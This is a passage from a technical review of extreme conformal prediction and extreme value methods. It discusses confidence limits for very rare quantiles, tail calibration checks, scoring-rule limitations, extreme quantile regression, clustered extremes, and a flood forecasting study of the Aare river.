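Even a valid interval may be too wide to use. The table shows how far the upper end of the profile likelihood interval lies above the threshold, in units of σ, when the excesses match an exponential curve. It uses the average log-likelihood of such excesses, so the values for individual samples will differ from those in the table, often by a lot.

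| Calibration cases | Excesses | α = 0.001 | α = 0.0001 | α = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 42 | 1,200 | 110,000 |
| 3,163 | 158 | 10 | 40 | 210 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 14 | 32 |
| True 1 − α quantile | – | 3.9 | 6.2 | 8.5 |

In the running example, with 1,000 past errors, u = 10 and σ = 2, the true level at α = 0.0001 is 22.4. The rough correction in the previous section gave a limit of 27.8, but the profile likelihood limit is about 2,400. At such high confidence, the interval has to include tails with ξ as large as 1.1, because 50 exponential excesses are too few to rule them out. The proposition needs only a one-sided limit, which reduces the distance above u from 1,200σ to about 760σ, but this is still far too high to be useful for designing a flood wall.

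More data helps a lot. With 10,000 errors, the same calculation gives a limit of about 38, a wide margin that some users could still accept.

### The simulation study

Pasche and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with ten predictors, each uniform between −1 and 1. Only two of them affect the outcome, which is random noise with a scale between 1 and about 3.2. The noise is normal in one version and follows a Student t distribution in the other. The t distribution's degrees of freedom vary with one predictor from about 3 to nearly 10, so its ξ ranges from about 0.1 to 0.33.

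The experiments used calibration sets of 1,000, 3,163 and 10,000 cases and five miss rates from 0.001 to 0.00001, with 100 repetitions of each setting. In nine of the fifteen combinations, standard conformal prediction gives an infinite interval. Coverage was calculated from the known noise distribution instead of by counting misses. Counting would be imprecise at a miss rate of 0.00001, because even a million test cases would contain only about ten misses on average.

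Three base models supplied the initial forecasts. The first gave the true conditional quantiles, and the second was a neural network designed for extreme quantiles and trained on 5,000 cases. The third, a linear model, was poor because it can't follow a noise scale that peaks in the middle of the predictors' range. The proposition applies to all three because it puts no condition on the base model, but a poor model leaves more variation in the scores for the margin to cover.

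For Student t noise, using the estimated quantile itself as the correction gave too little coverage with small calibration sets and at the smallest miss rates. This is the plug-in problem from the previous section. The three kinds of confidence limit did much better, and in most settings their average coverage met the target.

Profile likelihood was the most conservative. With the true quantiles as forecasts, it met the target in every setting. With the neural network, it seemed to fall slightly short only at α = 0.00001 with 10,000 calibration cases, the largest calibration set. A larger set narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias from fixing the threshold at the 95th percentile.

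The bootstrap limits were less excessive at moderate miss rates but covered slightly too little at the smallest ones. Delta-method limits had similar coverage and, with small calibration sets, were numerically unstable at every miss rate. Bootstrap limits at this confidence also need a lot of computation. At α = 0.0001, the upper end of a two-sided percentile interval is the 99.9975th percentile of the resampled estimates, so the forecaster needs 40,000 resamples to expect one estimate above it.

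The main problem with profile likelihood was numerical. In the worst case, with 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.00001, the software failed to find a usable upper end in 85% of repetitions. The failure rate was at most 2% with 3,163 cases, and zero with 10,000. Pasche and colleagues explain that the likelihood is nearly flat in this region, so it is hard to find where it crosses the cutoff. A companion CRAN package, *ExtremeCI*, now uses a binary search that doesn't need a preset range. That could prevent many of these failures, but if the upper end really is 110,000 scale units above the threshold, it is of little use.

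They recommend using the profile likelihood limit when it is finite and the bootstrap limit otherwise. This is sensible for most of the settings they tried, but at the most extreme one, up to 85% of the published intervals would be bootstrap intervals, which tend to cover too little there.

For normal noise, all the methods were much more conservative, and the three kinds of confidence limit always covered more than necessary. At these thresholds a normal tail resembles a GPD with negative ξ, but a confidence interval for ξ from a small sample also includes positive values, which imply much higher quantiles.

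Before calibration, the neural network's forecasts covered too little, even though their squared error was low. After calibration with a confidence limit, the results were close to those with perfect forecasts. This is good evidence that calibration can repair a flawed quantile model, but weaker evidence for the guarantee, because rare failures can easily be absent from 100 repetitions. If one calibration set in 1,000 produced a limit with a true miss rate of 10%, that alone would add 0.0001 to the average miss rate, but 100 repetitions would have a 90% chance of including no such set.

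### The tail of the scores and the tail of the outcome

A forecaster could skip conformal prediction and fit a GPD directly to the largest outcomes. To see what the scores add, suppose half of all days are quiet and half are stormy, and the outcome is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 on quiet days and 3 on stormy days.

A model of the outcome's tail that ignores the weather would give the same limit every day. For an average miss rate of 1 in 10,000, that limit is 10.6, which is far too high on quiet days, while on stormy days outcomes exceed it twice as often as intended. A model that uses the weather could give limits of 3.7 on quiet days and 11.2 on stormy ones, each with the intended miss rate.

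An extreme value model with predictors can produce such limits without any conformal step. Modelling the scores has the advantage that they come from cases the model has not seen, so they include the effects of overfitting, missing predictors and a badly chosen tail. The direct approach assumes there are no such errors or relies on a separate check for them. These errors mattered for the neural network in the simulation.

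But pooling the scores can leave few stormy days among the highest scores. In the example with perfect forecasts, the scores on stormy days vary widely but are centred very low, because the forecast quantile is so high. About 98% of the scores above the 95th percentile come from quiet days, so in a calibration set of 1,000, only about one of the 50 excesses comes from a stormy day.

Above zero, where the final limit lies, the mix is very different. Stormy days produce half of the scores above zero and 95% of those above 1. The GPD is therefore fitted to the tail of quiet days and extrapolated to stormy ones. If the fitted curve described the quiet days perfectly but missed the stormy ones altogether, it would give half the true probability of exceeding zero. A wide confidence margin can hide this error in a small sample, but the margin shrinks as the calibration set grows.

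Dividing each score by an estimate of the current noise would solve the problem here, because scores from quiet and stormy periods would then have the same distribution. The final step would multiply B by the current noise estimate before adding it to the forecast. Pasche and colleagues describe a similar option for models that forecast an average and a spread, but warn that such scores tend to understate how much the uncertainty varies between cases. Still, scaled scores seem the safer choice for fitting a GPD when the noise level varies a lot and the model can estimate it reasonably well.

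### Three kinds of interval compared

The table compares standard conformal prediction, an extreme value model used alone, and extreme conformal prediction.

| | Standard conformal | Extreme value alone | Extreme conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Past and future cases are exchangeable | The outcome has a GPD tail above the threshold, and the model describes correctly how it varies with conditions | Past and future scores have the same distribution with a GPD tail above the threshold, and the confidence limit is valid |
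| Kind of guarantee | Average coverage of at least 1 − α for any n and any distribution | Approximate, for large samples | Average coverage of at least 1 − α if the confidence limit is valid, which theory supports only for large samples |
| Usable α with 1,000 calibration cases or excesses from 1,000 outcomes | Down to 1/1,001, but unsteady near that point | Any α in principle, with growing dependence on ξ | Any α in principle, but the profile limit is already very wide at 0.0001 |
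| Typical failure | An infinite interval | A finite limit that is too low, with no warning | A limit that is far too high, or no numerical solution; too low if the tail changes beyond the data |

Pasche and colleagues accept that extrapolating means losing the finite-sample guarantee. They compare this to conditional coverage, which conformal methods also can't guarantee in finite samples, so statisticians study it in the limit of large samples.

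The forecaster can keep part of the conformal guarantee by using B or the largest calibration score, whichever is larger, as the margin. Under exchangeability, a margin at least as large as the largest of n calibration scores gives an average miss rate of at most 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 errors, that is at most 1 in 1,001 whatever the shape of the tail, and only the further reduction to 1 in 10,000 depends on the GPD and the confidence interval. When α is at least 1/(n + 1), the standard conformal interval is finite and usually narrower, so there is little reason to use the extreme value version unless the ranked scores vary too much from sample to sample.

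Splitting the data between training and calibration also leaves fewer cases for fitting the tail. With 2,000 cases divided equally, the score model has 50 excesses above its 95th percentile, while a direct model of the outcome would have 100. Judging by the widths calculated above, that could change the limit considerably. Pasche and colleagues outline a version based on full conformal prediction, which avoids the split but requires refitting both the model and the GPD for each candidate value. They leave open whether the gain would be worth the computation. The fitted scores would also depend on the new case, so the multiplication in their proof would no longer hold. A forecaster would have to rely on the bound α₁ + α₂ and on a confidence limit that remains valid under that dependence.

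## How to check an interval that should almost never be missed

The obvious way to check a prediction limit is to count how often observations exceed it, but at α = 0.0001 this takes a very long record. The Aare river study in the next section covers 38 years of daily forecasts, or about 13,900 days, in which observations should exceed a correct limit about 1.4 times on average. A correct limit has a 25% chance of no misses over that period, and a limit with double the target miss rate still has a 6% chance.

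Suppose the forecaster distrusts the limit after five or more misses. The table shows how often this rule would catch a bad limit, assuming days are independent.

| True miss rate | Expected misses in 38 years | Chance of no misses | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the target) | 1.4 | 25% | 1.4% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 6% | 15% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 4.2 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 82% |

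So 38 years is enough to detect a limit that fails five times as often as it should, but not one that fails twice as often. The forecaster needs about 30,000 forecasts without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the same number as for the tolerance limit in the first section. A limit with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. The forecaster needs about 90,000 forecasts, or nearly 250 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled miss rate with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

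Combining records from many sites gives more forecasts to check, but one storm can cause misses at dozens of gauges on the same day. The effective number of forecasts is then much smaller than the total.

### Overall calibration and average scores

Many methods issue a whole forecast distribution F, which can perform well overall even if its tail is wrong. The usual calibration check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that F gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

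Testing whether PIT values are uniform is very insensitive to errors in the tail. Suppose observations exceed the forecast's 0.999 quantile twice as often as they should, while the rest of the distribution is about right. The distribution of PIT values then differs from uniform by only 0.001. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity, would need about 1.8 million forecasts before a gap that small reached its 5% critical value. Counting misses at that quantile would need about 9,000 forecasts to detect the same error.

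Average scores have a similar problem. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and it is proper if issuing the true distribution minimises the expected penalty. A popular one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz,

where the indicator 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observation y is at most z and 0 otherwise.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Suppose the true distribution is G, and a forecaster issues a mixture that gives weight 1 − λ to G and weight λ to F, a distribution with a heavier tail. However small λ is, the mixture has the tail of F at sufficiently extreme values. But its expected penalty exceeds the best possible one by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a constant,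 a bound that shrinks to zero with λ.

For example, let G be exponential with mean 1, and let F be a GPD with σ = 1 and ξ = 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the mixture's expected CRPS is 0.500006, compared with 0.5 for G. Its 1-in-10,000 level is 18.0, compared with 9.2 for G, and its 1-in-a-million level is 198, compared with 13.8. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using several scoring rules together does not solve this problem. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which compares forecasts by such scores, lists the problem among the limitations of its approach.

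Asking the forecaster to report only the shape parameter ξ does not help either. Suppose the true ξ always had the best expected score under some scoring rule, and consider mixtures of two distributions, one with ξ = 0.1 and one with ξ = 0.5. Any mixture with positive weight on the heavier-tailed distribution has ξ = 0.5, so reporting 0.5 should score better than reporting 0.1. But the difference in expected score changes linearly with that weight, and reporting 0.1 must score better when the weight is zero. The two reports therefore have equal expected scores at some positive weight, which contradicts the assumption.

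Even a clear difference in score may not show whether a forecast puts extreme levels too low or too high. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the expected CRPS when both the truth and the forecast are GPDs. If the truth has σ = 1 and ξ = 0.1, its 1-in-10,000 level is 15.1. By this formula, one forecast that puts the level at 5.8 and another that puts it at 35 can both have an expected score of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the truth.

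A forecaster who issues only a limit can use the quantile score, one of the tools for the upper tail in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir, 2012). At α = 0.0001, the penalty is 0.0001 for each unit by which the limit exceeds the observation, and 0.9999 for each unit by which the observation exceeds the limit. The score is proper, but if the record contains no misses, a slightly lower limit always scores better. Over 38 years, the constant margin with the best average score would equal the second-largest forecast error, regardless of the tail's shape beyond it.

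### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the days when an extreme occurred rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation. Each outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ varies from case to case with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ, a second forecaster always issues the overall distribution of outcomes, and an "extremist" knows μ but adds 2.5 to it.

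| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, outcomes above 1.64 | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Overall distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the top 5% of outcomes. Most of the variation is unpredictable, so an outcome of 2.1 usually comes from a case where μ was only about 0.7. The perfect forecast looks much too low in such a case, although nobody could have done better. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that sorting cases by outcome is enough to create this bias. The bias is weaker when outcomes are more predictable, and the perfect forecaster scores best on the extremes too when μ explains nearly all the variation.

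If forecasts are scored only on days when the outcome exceeds a level r, a forecaster scores best by issuing the distribution of outcomes given that they exceed r every day. For example, a flood forecaster would score best by forecasting a flood every day.

One sound alternative is to choose the days by something the forecaster knew in advance. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir say that a subset for checking calibration must not depend on the observations, so it could consist of days when the forecast gave a high chance of flooding. Another sound alternative is to keep every day but restrict the CRPS integral to values of z above r, which penalizes the extremist for all the false alarms. With r = 1.64, this weighted score is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the overall distribution and 0.575 for the extremist.

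Weighted scores are still proper scores, so the theorem about tails applies to them too. Taillardat and colleagues show that the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can reverse as r rises, so a forecaster could publish results only for a threshold that favors their forecast. Weighted scores don't necessarily make better use of scarce data, either. When Lerch and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a Student t distribution, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score were more powerful at extreme thresholds than tests based on weighted scores. The ordinary score also uses differences in the middle of the distribution, which helps only if those differences give information about the tail.

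### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. Tail calibration has two parts, both for outcomes above a high threshold t.

The first part of the check is whether outcomes exceed t as often as forecast. The occurrence ratio is the number of observations above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. It should be close to 1. A ratio of 2 means outcomes exceeded t twice as often as forecast.

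The second part concerns how large the exceedances are. For each observation y above t, the forecaster computes

z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and y. These severity values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the forecast tail is too light.

The occurrence and severity checks are both necessary. A forecast that makes every tail probability ten times too large has uniform severity values but an occurrence ratio of 0.1. The opposite failure occurs if a forecaster has the right distribution of conditions but matches them to the wrong days. Exceedances happen as often as forecast on average, but the largest outcomes come on days with heavy conditions that the forecaster did not anticipate, so the severity values cluster near 1.

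Allen and colleagues also give an example of a forecast that is calibrated overall but not in the tail. In its simplest version, the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin and issues either a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 or one from 0 to 2. The PIT values are uniform between 0.5 and 1 for the first forecast and between 0 and 0.5 for the second. Together they are exactly uniform between 0 and 1, so the forecaster passes the usual check with any amount of data.

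When t = 0.9, the outcome exceeds it 10% of the time, but the two forecasts give probabilities of 5% and 55%, which average 30%. The occurrence ratio is therefore one third, and at t = 0.99 it is 0.04. The severity values are also wrong, because on days with the second forecast none of them exceeds 0.09.

Forecasters plot both parts at several thresholds, or combine them in one curve. The curve's height at each u between 0 and 1 is the number of exceedances with severity at most u, divided by the sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities. The curve should follow the diagonal.

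Allen and colleagues applied these plots to 81,548 one-day precipitation forecasts for 112 European stations in 2017 and 2018. They corrected a weather model's output in two ways, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a GEV. The logistic forecasts had a better average CRPS, but only by about 1%. Their tails were far too light at 10 and 15 mm, while the plots for the GEV forecasts looked good.

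The GEV did worse in formal tests. These rejected uniformity of the severity values at 5 mm (p = 0.00) and 10 mm (p = 0.01). At 15 mm the severity values passed, but the occurrence ratio had a p-value of 0.04. These tests treat forecasts for neighbouring stations as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small. The contrast with the logistic forecasts is still convincing, because those failed both tests at 10 and 15 mm with p-values of essentially zero.

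Like marginal coverage, tail calibration is an average over conditions, so a forecast can pass while being too low on every stormy day. The forecaster can draw separate plots for quiet and stormy days, but each plot will have fewer exceedances. An occurrence ratio of 1 is the right target for a forecast distribution, but not for a deliberately cautious limit. Extreme conformal prediction adds a confidence margin, so one should expect a ratio below 1.

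### Training for the tail

If checks show that the tail is poorly calibrated, the forecaster can change the model's training loss. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using three-day wind speed forecasts for 124 weather stations in the UK. They defined the tail as speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile, and added one of two terms to the CRPS in the training loss. One was a weighted CRPS for speeds above the threshold. The other was a penalty for tail miscalibration, measured as the average distance between the diagonal and a curve like the one above.

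For a simple linear model, the direct penalty reduced tail miscalibration by 65% on new data, but it raised overall miscalibration by 187% and worsened the CRPS by about 5%. The 187% increase is large because the original model was well calibrated overall. In absolute terms, the tail improved by more than overall calibration worsened. Adding the weighted CRPS instead reduced tail miscalibration by 45%, raised overall miscalibration by 14%, and barely changed the CRPS.

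They also trained a neural network 100 times, changing only the randomness in training. The 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor. So if a forecaster picks a network by its average score, its tail calibration is largely a matter of chance. For these networks, the weighted CRPS reduced average tail miscalibration by 49%, while the direct penalty reduced it by only 2%. The weighted score therefore seems the better default, at least at thresholds like this one. Wessel and colleagues write that they had too little data to study higher thresholds.

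### Correcting a finished forecast

Retraining is not always possible. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, correct the forecasts of an existing model at one threshold chosen in advance, such as the capacity of a power grid. Their method, PostTail, uses a separate calibration set and goes like this:

1. Fit a smooth curve that converts the forecast probability of exceeding t into the frequency with which exceedances followed such forecasts.
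2. Collect the severity values of the calibration exceedances, and use their observed distribution to correct the shape of the forecast above t. To limit noise, blend 90% of this correction with 10% of the original shape.
3. Join the corrected tail to the original forecast below t, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

They tested PostTail on eight public regression datasets, with t at the 90th percentile. For models trained on the CRPS, the average distance of the combined curve from the diagonal fell from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. An ordinary correction of the whole PIT distribution reduced that distance only to 16.5, though it gave better overall calibration. For models already trained with a tail penalty, PostTail improved tail calibration further but made both the CRPS and its weighted version slightly worse.

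Some of the remaining 13.6 points must be noise, because four of the eight datasets had at most 12 exceedances in each test set. With only five exceedances, even a perfect forecast's severity values would lie about 14 points from uniform on average. The correction can also make a forecast worse when there are few calibration exceedances. In simulations with about five of them and a forecast that needed no correction, the full correction increased the distance from uniform by 26 points. Weighting the correction by m/(m + 50), where m is the number of calibration exceedances, cut the increase to less than 1 point.

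PostTail is a poor tool for much rarer levels. As in conformal prediction, the observed distribution has no probability above the largest severity value in the calibration set, so the corrected tail keeps only a tenth of the original probability there. Suppose a forecast is already perfect, t is the 95th percentile, the calibration set has 50 exceedances, and step 1 changes nothing. The corrected 1-in-10,000 limit would then fail about 6 times in 10,000 on average, or about 1.8 times with the weight m/(m + 50). This does not count against the method's intended use, because Shahroudi and Kull designed it for reliability at the chosen threshold, but a forecaster who needs the 1-in-10,000 level should not take it from the corrected curve.

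### Levels beyond the highest threshold reached

The practical way to check a very rare limit is to check the same method at less extreme levels. Over 38 years, daily observations should exceed the 0.99 quantile about 139 times. If days are independent, the standard error of the occurrence ratio is about 8.5% at that level, 27% at the 0.999 quantile, and 85% at the 0.9999 quantile. Good results at the first two levels are evidence that the method works there, but they support the 0.9999 limit only if the tail keeps the same form out to that level.

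The formal definition of tail calibration lets the threshold rise to the upper end of the distribution, which no record can reach. Allen and colleagues prove that tail calibration amounts to having the right GPD shape and scale in the limit, provided that the outcome lies in a domain of attraction, the forecast tails approach a fixed GPD and the occurrence ratio approaches 1. Using a check at a threshold within the data to support an interval limit further out therefore relies on the same assumptions as the fitted curve. Testing the extrapolation separately requires cases with a known answer, which a later section covers.

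In the earlier example, where the tail of the exponential errors changes at 9.2, a forecaster who issued the exponential distribution every day would be tail calibrated at every threshold that 38 years of data could test. But errors would exceed their 1-in-a-million limit about nine times as often as intended.

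## Forecasts that depend on current conditions, season and trend

Conformal and extreme value methods both assume that the future case comes from the same distribution as the past ones. River flow doesn't meet this assumption, because snowmelt and summer storms make high flows much more likely in June than in January. A forecasting model's errors often follow the same seasonal pattern.

A small change in the distribution can increase the miss rate by a larger factor further out in the tail. Suppose forecast errors are normal and their standard deviation rises by 10% after calibration. A limit with a target miss rate of 1% then fails 1.7 times as often as intended, while a limit with a target of 1 in 10,000 fails 3.6 times as often. Heavy tails are less sensitive. If the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, the factor is 1.33 at both levels.

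A forecaster can model how the distribution depends on current conditions, so that what the model leaves unexplained is more stable. They can also give more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. Many forecasters do both.

### Extreme quantile regression

Extreme quantile regression estimates a very high quantile of the outcome given predictors such as recent rainfall. Extreme conformal prediction uses it for the initial forecast, before any calibration. Ordinary quantile regression finds the function of the predictors with the best average quantile score, which works only if enough observations lie above the target quantile. Engelke and colleagues describe the usual way to go further:

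1. Choose a moderately high level that observations exceed with probability p₀, such as 0.05, and estimate it by ordinary quantile regression. This gives a threshold u(x) that depends on the predictors x.
2. For each past case above its own threshold, record the excess.
3. Fit a GPD to the excesses, with a scale σ(x) and a shape ξ(x) that also depend on the predictors.
4. For a much smaller probability p, forecast the level u(x) + [σ(x)/ξ(x)][(p₀/p)^ξ(x) − 1].

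This is the earlier extrapolation formula with parameters that change from day to day. The threshold also changes, so a January flow can count as an exceedance even if the same flow would fall below the threshold in June.

The methods differ mainly in how they let σ and ξ vary, and *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) lists the main families. Additive models fit a smooth curve to each predictor and add the curves. A random forest repeatedly sorts past days into groups with similar predictors, weights each day by how often it lands in the same group as today, and fits the GPD with those weights. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) instead uses forest weights to fit a GEV to block maxima. Boosting builds σ(x) and ξ(x) from many small decision trees, each improving on the fit so far. A neural network computes both parameters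 from the predictors and trains on the GPD likelihood.

### What a varying shape parameter assumes

If ξ depends on the predictors, the domain-of-attraction assumption has to hold under each set of conditions, and u(x) has to be high enough under all of them. The parameters also have to change gradually with the predictors, because the forecaster rarely sees the same conditions twice and must learn from similar days.

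Fitting the tail to current conditions leaves few exceedances for each forecast. If a record has 500 exceedances and a forest in effect uses a tenth of them for today's forecast, the standard error of ξ from those 50 is about 0.17 when ξ = 0.2. In the simulations of extreme conformal prediction, the true ξ varied between about 0.1 and 0.33, a range of less than one and a half standard errors. In the running example with u = 10 and σ = 2, increasing ξ across that range raises the 1-in-10,000 level from 27 to 51. A difference in ξ that changes the forecast a lot may therefore be very hard to detect in the data.

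One can avoid the problem by assuming that ξ is constant. The proportional tail model that Dombry and colleagues use assumes that, at high levels, conditions x multiply the overall probability of an exceedance by a fixed factor c(x). The forecast level is then

u + (σ/ξ)[(c(x)p₀/p)^ξ − 1],

where u, σ and ξ describe all days together. All the exceedances help to estimate ξ, and only c(x) has to come from similar days.

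For example, suppose that u = 10, σ = 2, p₀ = 0.05 and ξ = 0.2, and that storms occur on a tenth of days and multiply the chance of an exceedance by 5. The factor on other days must be 0.56, because the factor averages 1 over all days. The 1-in-10,000 level is then 47.8 on stormy days and 30.8 on other days, compared with 34.7 if the forecaster ignores the weather.

The model suits heavy tails whose scale changes with conditions. If ξ = 0.2, tripling the scale multiplies the probability of exceeding any very high level by 3⁵, or 243. The model doesn't suit normal tails. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 on quiet days and 3 on stormy ones, the share of exceedances from quiet days falls to zero as the level rises, so no fixed positive factor works for quiet days.

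All these methods extrapolate the outcome, but today's predictors may also lie outside the training data. A forest gives much the same forecast for record rainfall as for the heaviest rainfall in its training data. Engelke and colleagues describe a method that rescales the predictor and the outcome so that the typical outcome becomes roughly linear in the predictor at extreme values, and then extends the line. This adds an assumption about how the two variables are related in the tail. For floods, it may matter as much as the GPD, since the most dangerous flows probably follow unusual rainfall.

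### Clustered extremes

As with errors in wet spells, clustered extremes carry less information about the tail than the same number of independent ones. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, work out how much this widens the uncertainty. With k exceedances, the variance of the estimated ξ is approximately

[(1 + ξ)²/k] × [1 + 2(χ₁ + χ₂ + …)],

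where χᵢ is the probability that the series is above a very high threshold i steps after an exceedance. For independent data every χᵢ is zero.

In one of their simulated series, each value is 80% of the previous one plus a very heavy-tailed shock. For this series χᵢ = 0.8ⁱ, so the second factor is 9, and 50 exceedances give about as much information about ξ as five or six independent ones.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis treats the exceedances as independent, so its intervals are much too narrow. Carl and colleagues use the clustering of exceedances in the data to estimate the extra variance, and widen the posterior to match. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true 1-in-1,000 level, with 1,000 observations and 50 exceedances.

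| Simulated series | Ordinary posterior | Adjusted posterior | Symmetric large-sample interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 80% of its value, ξ = 1 | 45% | 83% | 51% |
| Same, with each shock also carrying over to the next step, ξ = 0.5 | 55% | 91% | 61% |
| Volatile and calm periods alternate, ξ ≈ 0.49 | 78% | 93% | 73% |

The symmetric interval already allows for dependence, so its low coverage has other causes, including the asymmetry that makes delta-method intervals unreliable. More data doesn't fix the ordinary posterior's low coverage. For the first series, its coverage is still 45% with 4,000 observations and 400 exceedances, whereas the adjusted posterior reaches 92%. It therefore makes sense to check the scores for clustering before fitting a GPD in extreme conformal prediction.

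### A volatility model, then a GPD

Financial losses cluster because volatility does. Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey published a well-known remedy in 2000, which goes like this:

1. Fit a model of the daily mean and volatility. A common choice for volatility is GARCH, which calculates today's variance from a constant, yesterday's variance and the square of yesterday's surprise.
2. Divide each day's surprise by that day's estimated volatility. If the model is good, these residuals have roughly the same distribution every day and little dependence.
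3. Fit a GPD to the largest residuals and extrapolate to the required level.
4. Multiply that level by today's volatility and add today's expected loss.

Suppose the 1-in-1,000 level of the residuals is 4.5 and the expected loss is zero. The limit is then a 4.5% loss on a day with 1% volatility and a 13.5% loss on a day with 3% volatility. Calm days help to estimate the tail for turbulent ones. Scaling nonconformity scores by the current noise has the same benefit.

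The first premise now applies to the residuals. It fails if crises change the shape of the distribution as well as its scale, or if the volatility model reacts too slowly. Carl and colleagues prove that their adjusted posterior stays valid for residuals if the errors from the first step are small compared with the sampling error of the GPD fit.

They also simulated a series whose shocks have GARCH volatility. With 1,000 observations and 50 exceedances, the adjusted intervals for the next day's 1-in-1,000 level had 94% coverage, compared with 86% for the ordinary posterior. But they modelled only the mean in the first step, so the estimated level moves with the expected value and does not rise after a turbulent day. The simulation therefore does not test the full two-step method.

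### Weighting past cases

Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration score a weight between 0 and 1 according to how closely its case resembles the new one. The extra score at infinity has weight 1. The margin is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α of the total weight.

If the calibration weights sum to W, the point at infinity has a share 1/(W + 1) of the total weight, so the interval is infinite when the miss rate α is below 1/(W + 1). W takes the place of n. If a forecaster allows for drift by reducing the weights by 1% for each day into the past, the weights sum to at most 99, and the interval is infinite for any miss rate below 1%, even with a century of data.

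Pasche and colleagues extend extreme conformal prediction in the same way, by multiplying each excess's contribution to the GPD log-likelihood by its weight. The limit stays finite when W is small, but weighting still leaves less data for the fit. For estimating parameters, a set of unequal weights is equivalent to about (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted cases, or about 200 cases if the weights fall by 1% a day. A threshold at the 95th percentile then leaves the equivalent of ten exceedances, and the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 0.38 if the true value is 0.2. Weights that fall more slowly retain more data, but more of it comes from before any change.

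The scale of the weights affects the width of a profile likelihood interval but not the estimates. Doubling every weight doubles the log-likelihood, which narrows the interval as if the forecaster had twice as much data. In large samples, the interval has about the right width if the weights of the exceedances are scaled so that their sum equals the sum of their squares.

With weighting, the guarantee is no longer exact, because the weighted cases still differ from the new one. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, builds on a 2023 theorem of Rina Foygel Barber and coauthors to bound the miss rate. If the scores are independent given the history of market conditions, the miss rate is at most α plus twice the weighted average total variation distance between the past score distributions and today's. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities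 that two distributions assign to the same event.

Like Vovk's bound in the first section, this one is of little use at small miss rates. If today's errors are normal with a standard deviation 1% larger than in the past, the added term is almost 0.01. For a target of 1%, the bound allows a miss rate of nearly 2%, although the actual rate would be about 1.06%. For a target of 1 in 10,000, it allows a miss rate about 100 times the target.

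### One-day-ahead forecasts for the Aare

The main test of weighted extreme conformal prediction on real data is Pasche and colleagues' study of the Aare at Bern, where floods have caused some of the most expensive damage recorded in Switzerland. The task is to predict an upper limit for the next day's average flow from the previous ten days of rainfall at six places in the catchment and flow at an upstream gauge.

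They trained the base models on data from 1939 to 1951, used the next ten years for calibration and the following 38 years for testing. There were five base models:

- a neural network that reads the ten days in sequence
- a gradient boosting model
- an additive model
- an autoregressive model for extreme quantiles
- a GPD fitted to all days together, which gives the same forecast every day

To allow for the seasons, they divided the year into 24 blocks of about 15 days and calculated a separate margin for each. A calibration day that is d blocks away from the forecast day has weight 1 + cos(2πd/24). The weight is 2 in the same block, 1 a quarter of a year away and 0 half a year away.

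Weighted conformal prediction needs weights of at most 1, so the weights here must be halved, and they then add up to half the number of calibration days. Ten years of data therefore count as about 1,826 days, and the standard interval is infinite at miss rates below about 1 in 1,827. This agrees with the reported results, in which intervals at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 were infinite with up to five years of calibration data.

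The weights do less harm to the GPD fit. Ten years have about 183 scores above the 95th percentile, and if these were spread evenly over the year, the weighted set would carry about as much information as 122 equally weighted scores. How the weights are scaled moderately affects the confidence limit. Under the usual large-sample approximation, the profile interval would be about 18% too narrow with weights between 0 and 2, and about 15% too wide with those weights halved.

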